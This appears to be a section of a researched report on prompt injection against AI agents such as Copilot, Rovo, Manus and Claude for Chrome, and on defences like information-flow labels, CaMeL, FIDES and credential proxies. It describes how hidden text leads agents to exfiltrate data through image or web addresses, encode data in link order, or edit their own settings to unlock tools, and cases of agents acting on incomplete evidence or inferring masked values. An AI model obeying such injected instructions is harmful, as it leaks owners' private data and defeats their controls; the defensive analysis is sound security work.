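SearchLeak shows how rough severity ratings are. Microsoft called it critical but gave it a score of 6.5, which The Next Web attributes to the need for a click. The Hacker News reports a score of 7.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database, but The Next Web checked the record and found 6.5 there too. An owner who patched only flaws with a score of 7 or more would patch SearchLeak at 7.5 but not at 6.5.

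CoSnitch, a second flaw found by Varonis, let attackers combine malicious links with false entries in Copilot's persistent memory (TechRadar, *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, August 2026). Microsoft patched the flaw on its servers.

In the same month, Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, demonstrated an attack whose exit is a live channel between the attacker and the chat. A malicious document opens the channel when a user asks Copilot about it. The attacker can then send prompts, read Copilot's replies and decide what to ask next.

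In EchoLeak, the attacker had to put every instruction in one email and guess what the mailbox contained. With a live channel, an attacker can first find out what is there and then ask for the most valuable file. The attacker can also reword a request that Copilot refuses. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, attackers who learned from failures in this way did much better.

The number of named attacks on Copilot, five in about 18 months, depends on how hard people searched as well as on how vulnerable the product is. Copilot has access to a great deal of confidential data, and at least three security companies have studied it repeatedly or in depth.

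### Manus

The same entry point has worked on an agent from another company. *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in October 2026 that researchers at Salt Labs had found a way around the guardrails of Manus, a general-purpose agent. As with Copilot, this was a demonstration of what an attacker could do, not a report of stolen data.

Manus, like Copilot, was vulnerable to a single email, which rules out the explanation that the weakness is particular to Microsoft's design. Two products from different companies are too few to prove a general rule, but they are consistent with the view that the weakness comes from putting a stranger's text in the model's context.

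### Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is an agent that works across Atlassian's office products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in August 2026, describes an attack in which an employee finds an online guide to organising tasks, uploads it and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Hidden text in the guide makes Rovo collect tickets and documents and add their contents to a web address. Rovo then opens that address, and the attacker reads the contents in the website's log.

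Rovo does not ask for approval at any point. PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, although the employee has to upload the file. The hidden text could also arrive through a connector or in a support ticket, and an attacker who used a ticket would not need to trick the employee into downloading anything.

Rovo has a setting that turns off web search for the whole organisation, but PromptArmor's attack worked even with web search off. The setting removed the tool that searches the web, through which hostile text could get in, but left the tool that opens the results, through which private data could still get out.

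If the employee returned to the chat later, they would see Rovo's suggestions for their tickets and no sign of the theft. A victim who sees a normal answer has nothing to report, so somebody would have to find the theft in the logs. This is one reason to be cautious when a vendor or researcher knows of no real attacks.

PromptArmor told Atlassian about the problem on May 23. Atlassian opened a case and thanked the researchers, but did not respond to their follow-up messages over more than two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings.

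Blocking that one tool would not have been enough, because Rovo also displays images from web addresses in its answers, and EchoLeak used such images to send data out. Forbidding the agent to write its own addresses would not be enough either. ChatGPT already had a rule of that kind when the security company Radware tested its connectors in 2025. BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data* explains that the attacker supplied a set of ready-made links, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by which links it opened and in what order. This did not break the rule, because ChatGPT opened the links without altering them. OpenAI released a fix on December 16, 2025.

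### Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is an extension, a small program added to a browser, that lets Anthropic's Claude read pages and act on them. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security, published in July 2026, which found that any other extension in the same browser could take control of Claude for Chrome without using hostile text.

Claude for Chrome offers nine built-in tasks that the user starts with a click. The extension did not check whether a person had made the click, so another extension could fake one, and Claude would start the task and read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar. This is a confused deputy in nearly the form that Hardy described, because the other extension could start a program that had permission to read the user's mail even if it had no such permission itself.

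The attacker first needs to get an extension into the victim's browser, which is harder than sending an email. They might publish a useful-looking extension or take over one that people already use. They are also limited, at least at first, to the nine tasks that Anthropic provided.

Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default, and as critical if the user has turned on the mode in which Claude acts without asking, because the user then sees no permission request before Claude reads the data.

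This flaw would have existed even if the model never obeyed injected instructions. The fake click looked like a genuine request from the user, and nothing in the request's wording was suspicious. Only the extension's code could have told a real click from a fake one.

### Which boundary failed most often

The table compares the five main cases. "Unconfirmed" marks details that are not clear enough to compare.

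| Case | Entry | Boundary crossed | Authority used | Exit | User action needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Outside content to context, then output to action | Employee's Microsoft account | Image address | Ask Copilot a question | Yes |
| ReLeak | Email | Outside content to context, then output to action | Employee's Microsoft account | Image address, saved file or code | Ask Copilot a question | Yes, September to November 2026 |
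| Manus | Email | Outside content to context | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Rovo | Uploaded file | Outside content to context, then output to action | Employee's Atlassian account and connectors | Web address that the agent opens | Upload the file and ask for help | None when published |
| Claude for Chrome | Another extension | One extension to another | User's Google account | Unconfirmed | Install the other extension | Unconfirmed |

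The boundary between outside content and the model's context failed in four of the five cases. In at least three of those four, the boundary between the model's output and an action also failed, because the software sent a request to an address the attacker had chosen. The letting agency's defences failed at the same two boundaries. All three of those attacks also sent data out, the third part of the lethal trifecta, through a feature that few customers would think of as communication, such as displaying a picture.

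The set is small and biased towards this result. Security companies look for prompt injection because they know it tends to work, and they rarely publish attempts that failed. PromptArmor alone lists findings on about ten other products, including Slack, Notion, Superhuman and Google's Antigravity. The table is good evidence that this boundary fails in many designs, but it can't show what share of agents are vulnerable.

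Some attacks on other products went further than data theft. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that researchers used a single web page to steal private conversations from Meta's assistant and take over a cloud machine. NebuSec, the company that found the flaws, says they have since been fixed.

Attacks on coding agents have progressed differently, from workspace files to computer use. Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, reviews a series of flaws that the researcher Johann Rehberger published in August 2025. In several of them, the owner had approved only a fairly harmless permission, which let the agent write files without asking. Injected text then made the agent edit its own settings file and add more dangerous tools to the list it could use freely.

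### How long customers were exposed

People who find a flaw usually keep it secret until the vendor has fixed it. This stops criminals from copying the attack, but until then customers don't know they have reason to disconnect a mailbox from the agent.

Cato reported the three ReLeak flaws between July 29 and August 20, so Microsoft took four to seven weeks to fix the code flaw and roughly 12 to 16 weeks for the other two. OpenAI took about three months to fix ZombieAgent. Varonis had reported Reprompt, a flaw in the separate product Copilot Personal, in August 2025. According to The Next Web, Microsoft patched it in January 2026, about five months later.

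These periods are minimums, since each flaw existed before anyone reported it. They are also long for products that change so quickly. Before Microsoft closed Copilot's image route, an owner might have connected the assistant to several more sources of data.

### Invoice fraud aimed at people and agents

News reports sometimes blur the difference between research and crime. Researchers developed ReLeak and reported the flaws to Microsoft months before *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) called it a "campaign" that aims to steal data from victims.

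*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails from a real campaign that the security company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. Most went to financial controllers, the people who oversee a company's accounts. Each contained an invoice for about $88,000, supposedly from a cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a founder or chief executive of the recipient's company, included a faked earlier conversation and mentioned a 10% discount that would soon expire.

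All of this is standard fraud. The new part was an instruction for any agent that processed the message, written in characters that mail programs do not display. The instruction was to forward the email and its invoice to an address that looked like it belonged to the company's accounts department.

The instruction asked the agent only to forward the email to the accounts department, not to pay anyone or reveal any data. If the agent had forwarded it, the invoice would have arrived from the financial controller's mailbox, which is more convincing than an email from a stranger. A person or an automated system might then have paid it.

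Several of the safeguards discussed earlier would have done little to stop this attack. No private data leaves the company, so the attack doesn't fit the lethal trifecta. The forwarding address appears to be in the target's own organisation, so a rule that let the agent write only to colleagues would probably have allowed it. The harmful step, the payment, happens after the agent has finished.

Each message in the campaign also gave the fraudster two chances to succeed, because the visible text was meant to persuade the controller and the hidden text was meant to manipulate the agent. Adding hidden text takes almost no effort, so fraudsters have a reason to include it even if few recipients use an agent that can forward mail.

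Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some repeated it in their summaries, and some identified it as an attack and advised the user to report the message. The tests don't show what happened at the companies that received such emails, and Trent reports no agent that obeyed and no payment that resulted. The campaign is therefore evidence only of an attempt, like the phishing emails that Barracuda found.

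### Alibaba Cloud's requests to agents

Instructions for agents can also come from a service that the owner has good reason to trust. In early December 2026, a developer who was managing an Alibaba Cloud account through an AI agent began to receive strange error messages. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba's official command-line tool had returned a long block of text addressed to the agent. The text asked for:

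- the computer's login name and the email address that the developer used for code
- its public internet address and, if it was a rented machine, the provider and region
- the name and model of the agent
- the address of the project's code
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and available tools

The developer had asked only routine questions about the account, none of which required this information. The last item could have been the most sensitive, because an agent's instructions may describe a company's unreleased product or its security rules.

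Alibaba Cloud confirmed on December 2 that it had sent the text. It said that the text was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and that it would use the information only for security. It also promised to stop returning such countermeasures as prompts.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the developer's later finding that a single request could produce the same response, as long as it carried the exact identifier of Alibaba's tool. The earlier hour of heavy use may have marked the developer's account, but this is a guess. Another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

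The developer also checked whether someone had intercepted the connection. The server had a valid certificate for Alibaba's own address, so the response almost certainly came from the company. The usual checks on a connection confirm who sent a message, but not whether an agent should obey it. Dehghantanha's survey considered what might happen if an attacker took over a trusted service, but this case did not require a takeover.

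Whether to call this an attack depends partly on Alibaba's intentions, because a cloud provider may legitimately want to know whether an automated client is abusing its service. Alibaba could have asked the account holder, but it put the request where an agent might answer without the account holder knowing. This has the same effect on the trust boundary whatever the motive.

The developer's agent didn't send the information. Nothing in The Hacker News' account indicates that any other agent did, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

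### Evidence of actual losses

The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026) reports that attackers used prompt injection against Meta AI to get past two-factor authentication, the extra check at login, and take over valuable Instagram accounts. If this is accurate, people lost control of their accounts without having an agent of their own, because the attackers would have misused authority that Meta had given to its assistant. But the report comes from a small security site and would need confirmation from Meta or an established investigator.

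*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents through indirect prompt injection, which suggests they expect to profit from it. Many fraudsters lack the skill to find a flaw like EchoLeak themselves, so ready-made tools could let more of them carry out these attacks.

This evidence doesn't show how often attacks succeed. A mail filter can count the hostile messages it catches, but it can't tell how many agents obeyed the ones it missed. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many agents read such a message and what each was able to do. Vendors have some of this information in their logs, but owners mostly don't have it.

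### Connectors that change after approval

A vendor can open a new attack path by changing a tool that the owner approved months ago.

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, published in July 2026, tracked 2,517 existing connectors for the two assistants from mid-May to the end of June. In that period, 931 of them (37%) changed. Most of the changes did not involve permissions.

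| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools in existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed the information they ask for | 664 |
| Connectors that began to add instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New permission scopes requested | 86 |
| Connectors that changed the addresses they communicate with | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools that can create, edit or delete | 21 |
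| Individual tools that changed from read-only to able to write | 12 |

A permission scope is a category of access that the owner grants to a connector, such as reading files or sending mail. A few products accounted for most of the 86 new scopes. In PromptArmor's examples, Slack went from one scope to 34, Brex added 16 and Dropbox went from none to eight. If the total includes these, the three connectors account for 57 of the 86. At most 29 other connectors could have added the remaining 29 scopes, so no more than 32 of the 2,517 connectors, or about 1%, requested wider permissions.

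That is far less alarming than 37%, but a connector can become more dangerous without a new scope. If an owner has granted full access to a file store, the vendor can add a tool for deleting files that works under the existing permission. Google Drive's connector gained tools to delete, share, upload and overwrite files, and the number of its tools marked as destructive rose from nine to 16. Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools to 24, and the number that can write rose from three to ten. PromptArmor found that such changes rarely came with a notice or a new request for consent.

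Suppose the letting agency's owner reviewed a connector in May, correctly found that it had no sharing tool, and chose it for that reason, so that a stranger's email couldn't lead the agent to share a tenant's file. If the connector later gained a sharing tool, the owner would lose that protection without making any decision.

The study also found that 283 connectors began to add instructions. Much of this increase reflects vendors adopting a field for such instructions that ChatGPT introduced during the study. Most vendors use the field to explain how their connector works, but the text goes directly into the model's context and may affect what the model does beyond the connector. One vendor, Aleph, instructs the agent to submit feedback whenever a tool gives a poor result. PromptArmor warns that this feedback could contain sensitive data from the user's work.

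Many of the other changes are probably harmless, such as a spelling correction in a description or a new tool that adds another way to search. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors, so it benefits from a high count, and the total doesn't separate trivial changes from serious ones. The 21 connectors that stopped being read-only are a better measure of the risk to owners who relied on that limit. They make up less than 1% of the total, but the count covers only six weeks, and an owner may keep a connector for much longer.

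Approval may also cover more companies than the owner realises. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reports that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appeared to use a second AI service to answer requests. A tenant's file could pass from Claude to the connector's vendor and on to another company's model. The answer would come back to Claude as an ordinary tool result that didn't show which model had written it or what else that model had read.

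## Enforcing boundaries outside the model

Suppose the letting agency's file connector held only a read-only token. If the vendor later added a sharing tool, the agent could try to use it, but the file store would reject the request, even if the model followed every instruction in a stranger's email.

Controls like these still depend on someone setting them up properly. Microsoft meant to keep Copilot's code sandbox off the network, but the ReLeak researchers found a way to send data out of it. Such controls also block some work that the owner wants done.

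### Isolation

The simplest controls put things out of the agent's reach. Each covers only some of the four kinds of access.

| Control | Messaging | Workspace files | Connected services | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container for commands | Open | Protects files outside the container | Open, but hides tokens stored elsewhere on the disk | Covers commands, but not a browser outside the container |
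| Separate machine and accounts | Protects the owner's chats, but not the agent's own | Protects files the owner hasn't copied across | Protects accounts the owner hasn't connected | Protects the owner's computer |
| Network limits | Open if the chat service is on the approved list | Open to harmful edits | Open if the service is on the approved list | Cover uploads and web requests to other addresses |
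| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Mostly open | Open | Cover actions outside the token's scope | Open if a browser is signed in |
| Recipient allow-list | Covers messages to outsiders | Open | Covers mail, but not sharing links | Open |

The first three rows would have limited the damage in the scenario from Chen and colleagues, where a hostile GitHub issue leads an agent to send cloud credentials to an outside server and delete a project's version history. Each step works because the agent runs with the developer's file, shell and network privileges. The agent would find no credentials to read if it ran on a separate machine or in a container that held only the project. A network limit would stop it from reaching the outside server. None of these would save the version history, because it is in the folder the agent needs to edit, so the developer would also need a backup that the agent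 can't reach.

Containers can also leave open the main route for sending data out. In the booking-platform case, a container alone didn't lower the risk score because the agent could still send data by email and Telegram. Restricting network access to approved addresses can fail in a similar way. EchoLeak sent data out through an approved Microsoft address that would fetch content from other sites, so even one such service on an approved list can let data out.

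Credentials can be much narrower than they usually are. Millstone and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise one engineering project but holds a credential for many. OAuth, the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons, lets a service limit a token to certain kinds of access, and extensions allow tokens for a single resource. This works only if the system that issues the token has information about the agent's task and the service can enforce the limit, and many services offer no permission narrower than "read mail".

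A short token lifetime helps mainly against theft. If the letting agency's mail token expired after ten minutes, someone who copied it from a log that evening couldn't use it. The stranger's email would still do its harm in seconds, while the token was valid. Expiry also ends access even if the owner forgets to withdraw it, which is useful because Chen and colleagues found revocation to be one of the weakest areas in the research.

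### Rules about recipients

Removing a tool is safer than telling the model not to use it. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026), a small developer's account of its own mail connector, describes a setting that lets the agent file, label and draft messages but gives it none of the five tools that send them.

When the owner allows sending, the connector lets the agent write to addresses that have appeared in a message's From, To, Cc or Reply-To line. It refuses an address that has appeared only in a message's body or an attachment, unless the owner adds it to a settings file.

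This would probably have stopped the October invoice campaign, in which hidden text supplied the forwarding address. It wouldn't have protected the tenants' bank details, because the stranger's address was in the From line and the agent could have replied to it with the file attached. An attacker can also add a second address to the Cc line. A fixed list of recipients would block both routes, but it would also prevent the letting agency from answering new enquiries. Considus also requires the agent to set a confirmation flag before it sends anything, but acknowledges that a misled agent could set the flag itself.

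### Information-flow control

An allow-list controls whom the agent can write to, but not what it sends them. Information-flow control makes the permitted recipients depend on the data being sent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in which every piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have influenced the data. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data.

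1. **Labelling.** When a tool reads something, the software attaches labels to it. An email's readers, for example, are its sender and recipients.
2. **Combining.** If any part of a combination is untrusted, the whole is untrusted. Only people who may read every part may read the whole. If the owner, the bookkeeper and a landlord may read a rent ledger, and the owner, the bookkeeper and a plumber may read a repair invoice, only the owner and the bookkeeper may read a report based on both.
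3. **Model output.** Whatever the model writes gets the combined labels of everything in its context, because the software can't tell which parts influenced it.
4. **Checking.** Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the rules for that tool.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two rules. The "trusted action" rule allows a call only if no untrusted data has influenced it. The "permitted flow" rule allows data to go only to people who may read it. An action with serious consequences, such as a payment, must satisfy the trusted action rule. A tool that only sends data can satisfy either rule, because if no outsider has influenced the agent, the owner presumably wanted the data sent.

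Here is the letting agency's attack with these rules in place.

| Step | Integrity of the context | Who may read the context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner asks the agent to deal with the morning's mail | Trusted | Anyone | Allowed |
| The agent reads the stranger's enquiry | Untrusted | The owner and the stranger | Allowed |
| The agent opens the tenants' bank details | Untrusted | The owner | Allowed |
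| The agent sends the details to the stranger | Untrusted | The owner | **Blocked** |

The last step breaks both rules, because a stranger's text has influenced the agent and the stranger isn't allowed to read the file. The software doesn't have to recognise the hidden instruction, so rewording it wouldn't help the attacker. If the agent had skipped the file and only thanked the stranger for the enquiry, the reply would have gone through, since the stranger would have been allowed to read everything in the agent's context.

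Now suppose the enquiry is genuine and the sender wants to see the flat. The owner wants the agent to look in a private diary and offer a free time. Like the bank details, the viewing time is labelled as private data going to an outsider. The software decides from those labels alone, so it blocks this reply too, even though a viewing time is harmless. The owner could mark free viewing times as public, which takes some work in advance, or approve the message by hand.

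Long sessions make this worse. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes "label explosion", in which everything ends up with every label, making the labels useless. OpenClaw keeps an owner's private messages in one continuous session by default, so the first stranger's email of the day could leave the context untrusted until the owner cleared it. The paper suggests replacing strict labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. That would block less legitimate work, but the owner would lose the firm guarantee that makes labels attractive. The paper also recommends using labels in addition to least privilege, not in place of it.

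### CaMeL and FIDES

One way to avoid label explosion is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. In a design Willison proposed in 2023, a planner chooses the actions, and a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. The software stores the text and the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the planner can pass to tools without seeing their contents.

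CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, has the planner write the whole plan as a short program before any tool runs. For the morning's summary, the program would fetch the mail, have the quarantined model summarise each message and show the summaries to the owner. It has no step that opens the bank details, and the stranger's email can't add one because the planner has already finished. The stranger could still make the summary wrong, because the guarantee covers the program's steps but not all the content that passes through them.

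CaMeL also has policies that control which data may go into each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises these policies as "temporally local", meaning that they suit decisions about a single call better than rules about a sequence of calls, such as a weekly limit on refunds.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one action at a time. It hides a tool's result in a variable only if showing the result would make the labels on the planner's context stricter. The planner can open a variable, but its context then takes on the variable's labels, which rules out some actions. If the labels and rules are right, untrusted text can't influence a consequential action, and private data can't flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. An observer might still infer something about the data from the agent's choice of actions. ZombieAgent used this kind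 of channel when it spelled out data through the choice and order of links.

Some tasks can't go ahead until the planner knows what an email contains. If the owner asks the agent to add a calendar entry for any meeting request, the planner has to find out whether the email contains one. FIDES allows the quarantined model to answer only "yes" or "no", and a policy can treat that answer as safe to act on, since one bit can't carry an instruction. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, object that one bit can be enough to make the planner choose a course of action the attacker prefers. They have a point, because if the letting agency's agent calls out a plumber whenever an email reports a burst pipe, a false "yes" could leave the owner paying for an unnecessary night-time callout.

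*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the design differently. The model that reads untrusted text keeps its tools, but labels restrict what it can do with them after reading that text. At the letting agency, it could read an enquiry and then look up the public listing for the flat, but it couldn't then issue a refund.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. The table shows their results with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The task figures come from runs without attacks, and each setting counts equally in the averages.

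| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% | 152 |
| Labels and checks only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% | 0 |

Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and continuing as normal. But the zeros are partly due to how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the test used it, whereas a real owner has to label fields without knowing which ones attackers will use.

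The system's rules required it to refuse many of the lost tasks. Several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also the aim of an injection. Other tasks failed because the model sometimes confused variable names. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so better planners should recover some of the lost tasks.

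According to Kolluri and colleagues, FIDES and CaMeL reduced completed tasks on AgentDojo by up to 30%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's cost as comparatively modest given how much more secure it was than simpler defences. Whether the cost is acceptable depends a lot on the alternative. Kolluri and colleagues argue that a careful owner of an unprotected agent would have to approve every consequential action, so the fair comparison is how much each agent can do without asking. With the model o3-mini, the results were:

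| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|
| No labels, with approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Labels and checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA, the successor to FIDES, lets the planner see the labels and rules, so it can look for a route that the checks will allow. The planner can also ask the owner to endorse a piece of data once, so that the owner doesn't have to approve each action based on it. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the owner can endorse the email and the agent does all ten.

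This is convenient but risky if the owner can't see everything in the email. If the owner endorsed the stranger's enquiry, its hidden instruction would become trusted text. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the endorsement screen to future work.

The comparison also matters less to an owner who would never have approved actions one by one, because for them the protected agent does less than an unprotected one.

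### Screens without labels

CaMeL and FIDES were designed for tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email", but a click might open a message or delete an account, depending on what is under the pointer. A screenshot also has no labels to separate the mail program's buttons from text written by a stranger. The agent often can't choose its next step until it has seen the screen, so keeping the planner away from the screen seems to rule out computer use.

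In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner for a computer-use agent writes a complete program in advance, with branches for whatever the screen might show. A separate vision model checks the screen for details such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and its output determines which branch runs. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo. About half of each program went unused in a given run.

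The team reported keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts worked. With a single attempt, the figure was 28%, which is closer to what an owner would experience.

An attacker can't add steps to these programs but can try to influence which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because the program had a branch for handling such notices. They tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and having a second model check the first, and found attacks that got past both. They left out CaMeL's policies on data, which are hard to apply to clicks, so the result is a worst case for this type of design.

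### Masking the screen

SA-CUA, a system by Seip and colleagues, lets the planner see part of the screen. It first covers the content of every page and program, leaving only the surrounding interface visible, such as menus and toolbars. It then uncovers regions that an outsider can't have written. It finds these regions using the accessibility tree, a description of the screen's elements that programs provide for screen readers. The planner can't click or type in a covered region.

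A quarantined model can read the covered parts and extract a value, such as an email address, which the planner doesn't see at first. Before the agent can act on the value, the software has to verify it against a source that the attacker doesn't control. If an email claims to come from a colleague, the software compares the address with the owner's contact book. An attacker can make this comparison fail but can't get a different address accepted. This protects against lookalike addresses, which a type check would miss because they are valid email addresses.

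The table shows results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner. The first set of attacks adapts tasks from RedTeamCUA, the test by Liao and colleagues.

| | No protection | CaMeL for computer use | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **65 tasks with injected instructions** | | | |
| Attacks that succeeded | 38.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed | 98.5% | 27.7% | 81.5% |
| **78 tasks with a false value** | | | |
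| Attacks that succeeded | 38.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed | 60.3% | 29.5% | 69.2% |
| **Tasks without an attack** | | | |
| 36 desktop tasks completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| 99 web tasks completed | 91.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

SA-CUA does far better than the earlier design, but the last two rows are the best guide to everyday use. Its verification methods were developed on the same tasks used for the attacks, so the higher completion rates on those tasks may overstate its performance. On the web tasks without attacks, protection reduced the agent's completion rate by almost half.

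Masking also hides much of what the planner needs. On 160 hand-labelled screens, SA-CUA hid all free text from outsiders, but it also hid 62% of the trusted elements when GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the rules and 77% when a smaller model did. It used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times with caching.

The system cannot handle some tasks, such as finding and buying a laptop with certain features, because the only evidence for those features may be the seller's own description, with no independent source to confirm it. The system also relies on a few sources that outsiders can write to. It treats GitHub as a reference, for example, because otherwise the agent could never verify which project to install.

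SA-CUA protects the agent from manipulation but doesn't guarantee confidentiality. The agent could still put private information in a public post by mistake.

### Labels from website operators

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also covers confidentiality, but it needs websites to label the elements of their pages. A shop's operator, for example, would mark its own prices as trusted, customers' reviews as untrusted and a saved payment card as private. The software hides untrusted and private elements from the planner until the planner requests them, then applies rules like those in FIDES to each click, keystroke and visit to a new page.

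The researchers built 28 linked websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that once a model had read an attacker's text, the attacker could choose its output. Even then, no attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of five recent models, and the agents completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. The test assumed that the user approved only safe requests, which a tired owner would not always do.

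With Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES completed more tasks than the unprotected agent. The model provider's safety filter sometimes blocked the unprotected agent when the agent read documents containing passwords or phishing messages. SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by not showing those documents to the main model.

The weak point is that every label in this test was correct, while today's web has almost no such labels. Zverev and colleagues argue that adding them would be similar to adding accessibility information, which many operators already do. That seems optimistic, since Seip and colleagues found that accessibility information can omit visible parts of a page. If an operator forgot to mark a comment section, it would be trusted by default.

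The labels are also coarse. They list which websites may receive private data but can't distinguish all the people who use one website. A label that lets the agent send private data to the letting agency's bookkeeper through a webmail site could also let it send the data to a stranger. SPIDES would still ask the owner before the agent clicked "send" if a stranger's text had influenced it, but the confidentiality label alone wouldn't catch the wrong recipient.

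### A proxy between agent and services

Software can also check the requests that leave the browser instead of what happens on the screen. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, which does this. A rule about clicks makes little sense, but the web request a click produces shows whether the agent is posting a comment or changing a password. Zverev and colleagues note, however, that if the owner's task allows the agent to post a comment, ceLLMate doesn't track whether a stranger's text shaped that comment.

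Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda put a similar checkpoint between an agent and its connected services. Their proxy holds the real credential, so the agent can't leak it. The proxy can refuse a call, hold it for a person to decide, or narrow the request. Before passing a service's response to the agent, the proxy can remove whole records, delete fields or mask values. Whoever is responsible for the data sets the maximum access, which the agent's builder can reduce but not extend.

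At the letting agency, the proxy could give the agent a tenant's name and repair history while removing the bank account number. A hostile email couldn't extract the number through that connector, because the number would never enter the agent's context.

The protection depends on four assumptions:

- The platform tells the proxy which agent is calling, and the agent can't change this.
- Every call goes through the proxy.
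- The connector translates each request and response correctly.
- The policy matches what the data's owner intended.

Computer use can easily break the second assumption, because a signed-in browser bypasses the proxy just as it bypasses a read-only connector.

The researchers tested a simplified version on 71 tasks with four models, using imitations of the workplace services Jira and ServiceNow. All agents in this comparison had six written rules about handling data.

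| | Written rules only | Written rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Security failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Requested task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work completed safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

A security failure means that protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. With each group of similar tasks weighted equally regardless of size, the proxy reduced the failure rate by 41 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28 to 55).

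The second row exaggerates how much the proxy would interfere with an ordinary owner's tasks. The proxy should have let only five of the 71 tasks pass unchanged, and agents fulfilled 90% of those. Another twelve tasks asked for something the proxy was supposed to refuse or hold, and each was counted as unfulfilled when it did. The test shows that the proxy can enforce a policy, but five tasks are too few to show how often it would interfere on a normal day.

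### Who writes the policies

The proxy can remove a bank account number only if someone has told it which field contains one. In a 2026 survey that Millstone and colleagues cite, only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular MCP servers declared the structure of their output. For the rest, someone would have to write the description and update it regularly, since connectors change often, as PromptArmor found. A large company might assign this work to a security team, but the letting agency's owner would have to rely on a vendor.

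Christodorescu and colleagues hope software will eventually work out a policy from the owner's request, but they consider this an open research problem, partly because requests are often vague.

### Harm within the rules

A correct policy can still allow a harmful result. In four of 1,065 trials with the proxy, an agent gave a protected email address that had never entered its context, having worked it out from a person's name and the company's usual format. In another trial, the agent searched on a hidden field and reported how many records matched. By narrowing the search, it learned part of what the proxy was hiding. Blocking all searches on hidden fields would also break legitimate rules that use those fields to select records, and the researchers didn't test a narrower fix.

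In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tasks, the owner asked FIDES to change a password if there had been a suspicious payment. The planner saw a large amount, decided that the payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The rules allowed the change because only trusted data had influenced the decision, even though the planner hadn't looked at all the evidence.

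Small refunds that add up to a large loss are harder to stop, because the rules permit each one. Millstone and colleagues designed a rule that would check running totals, but the version they released and tested doesn't include it.

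## Relying on the model and the user to hold the boundary

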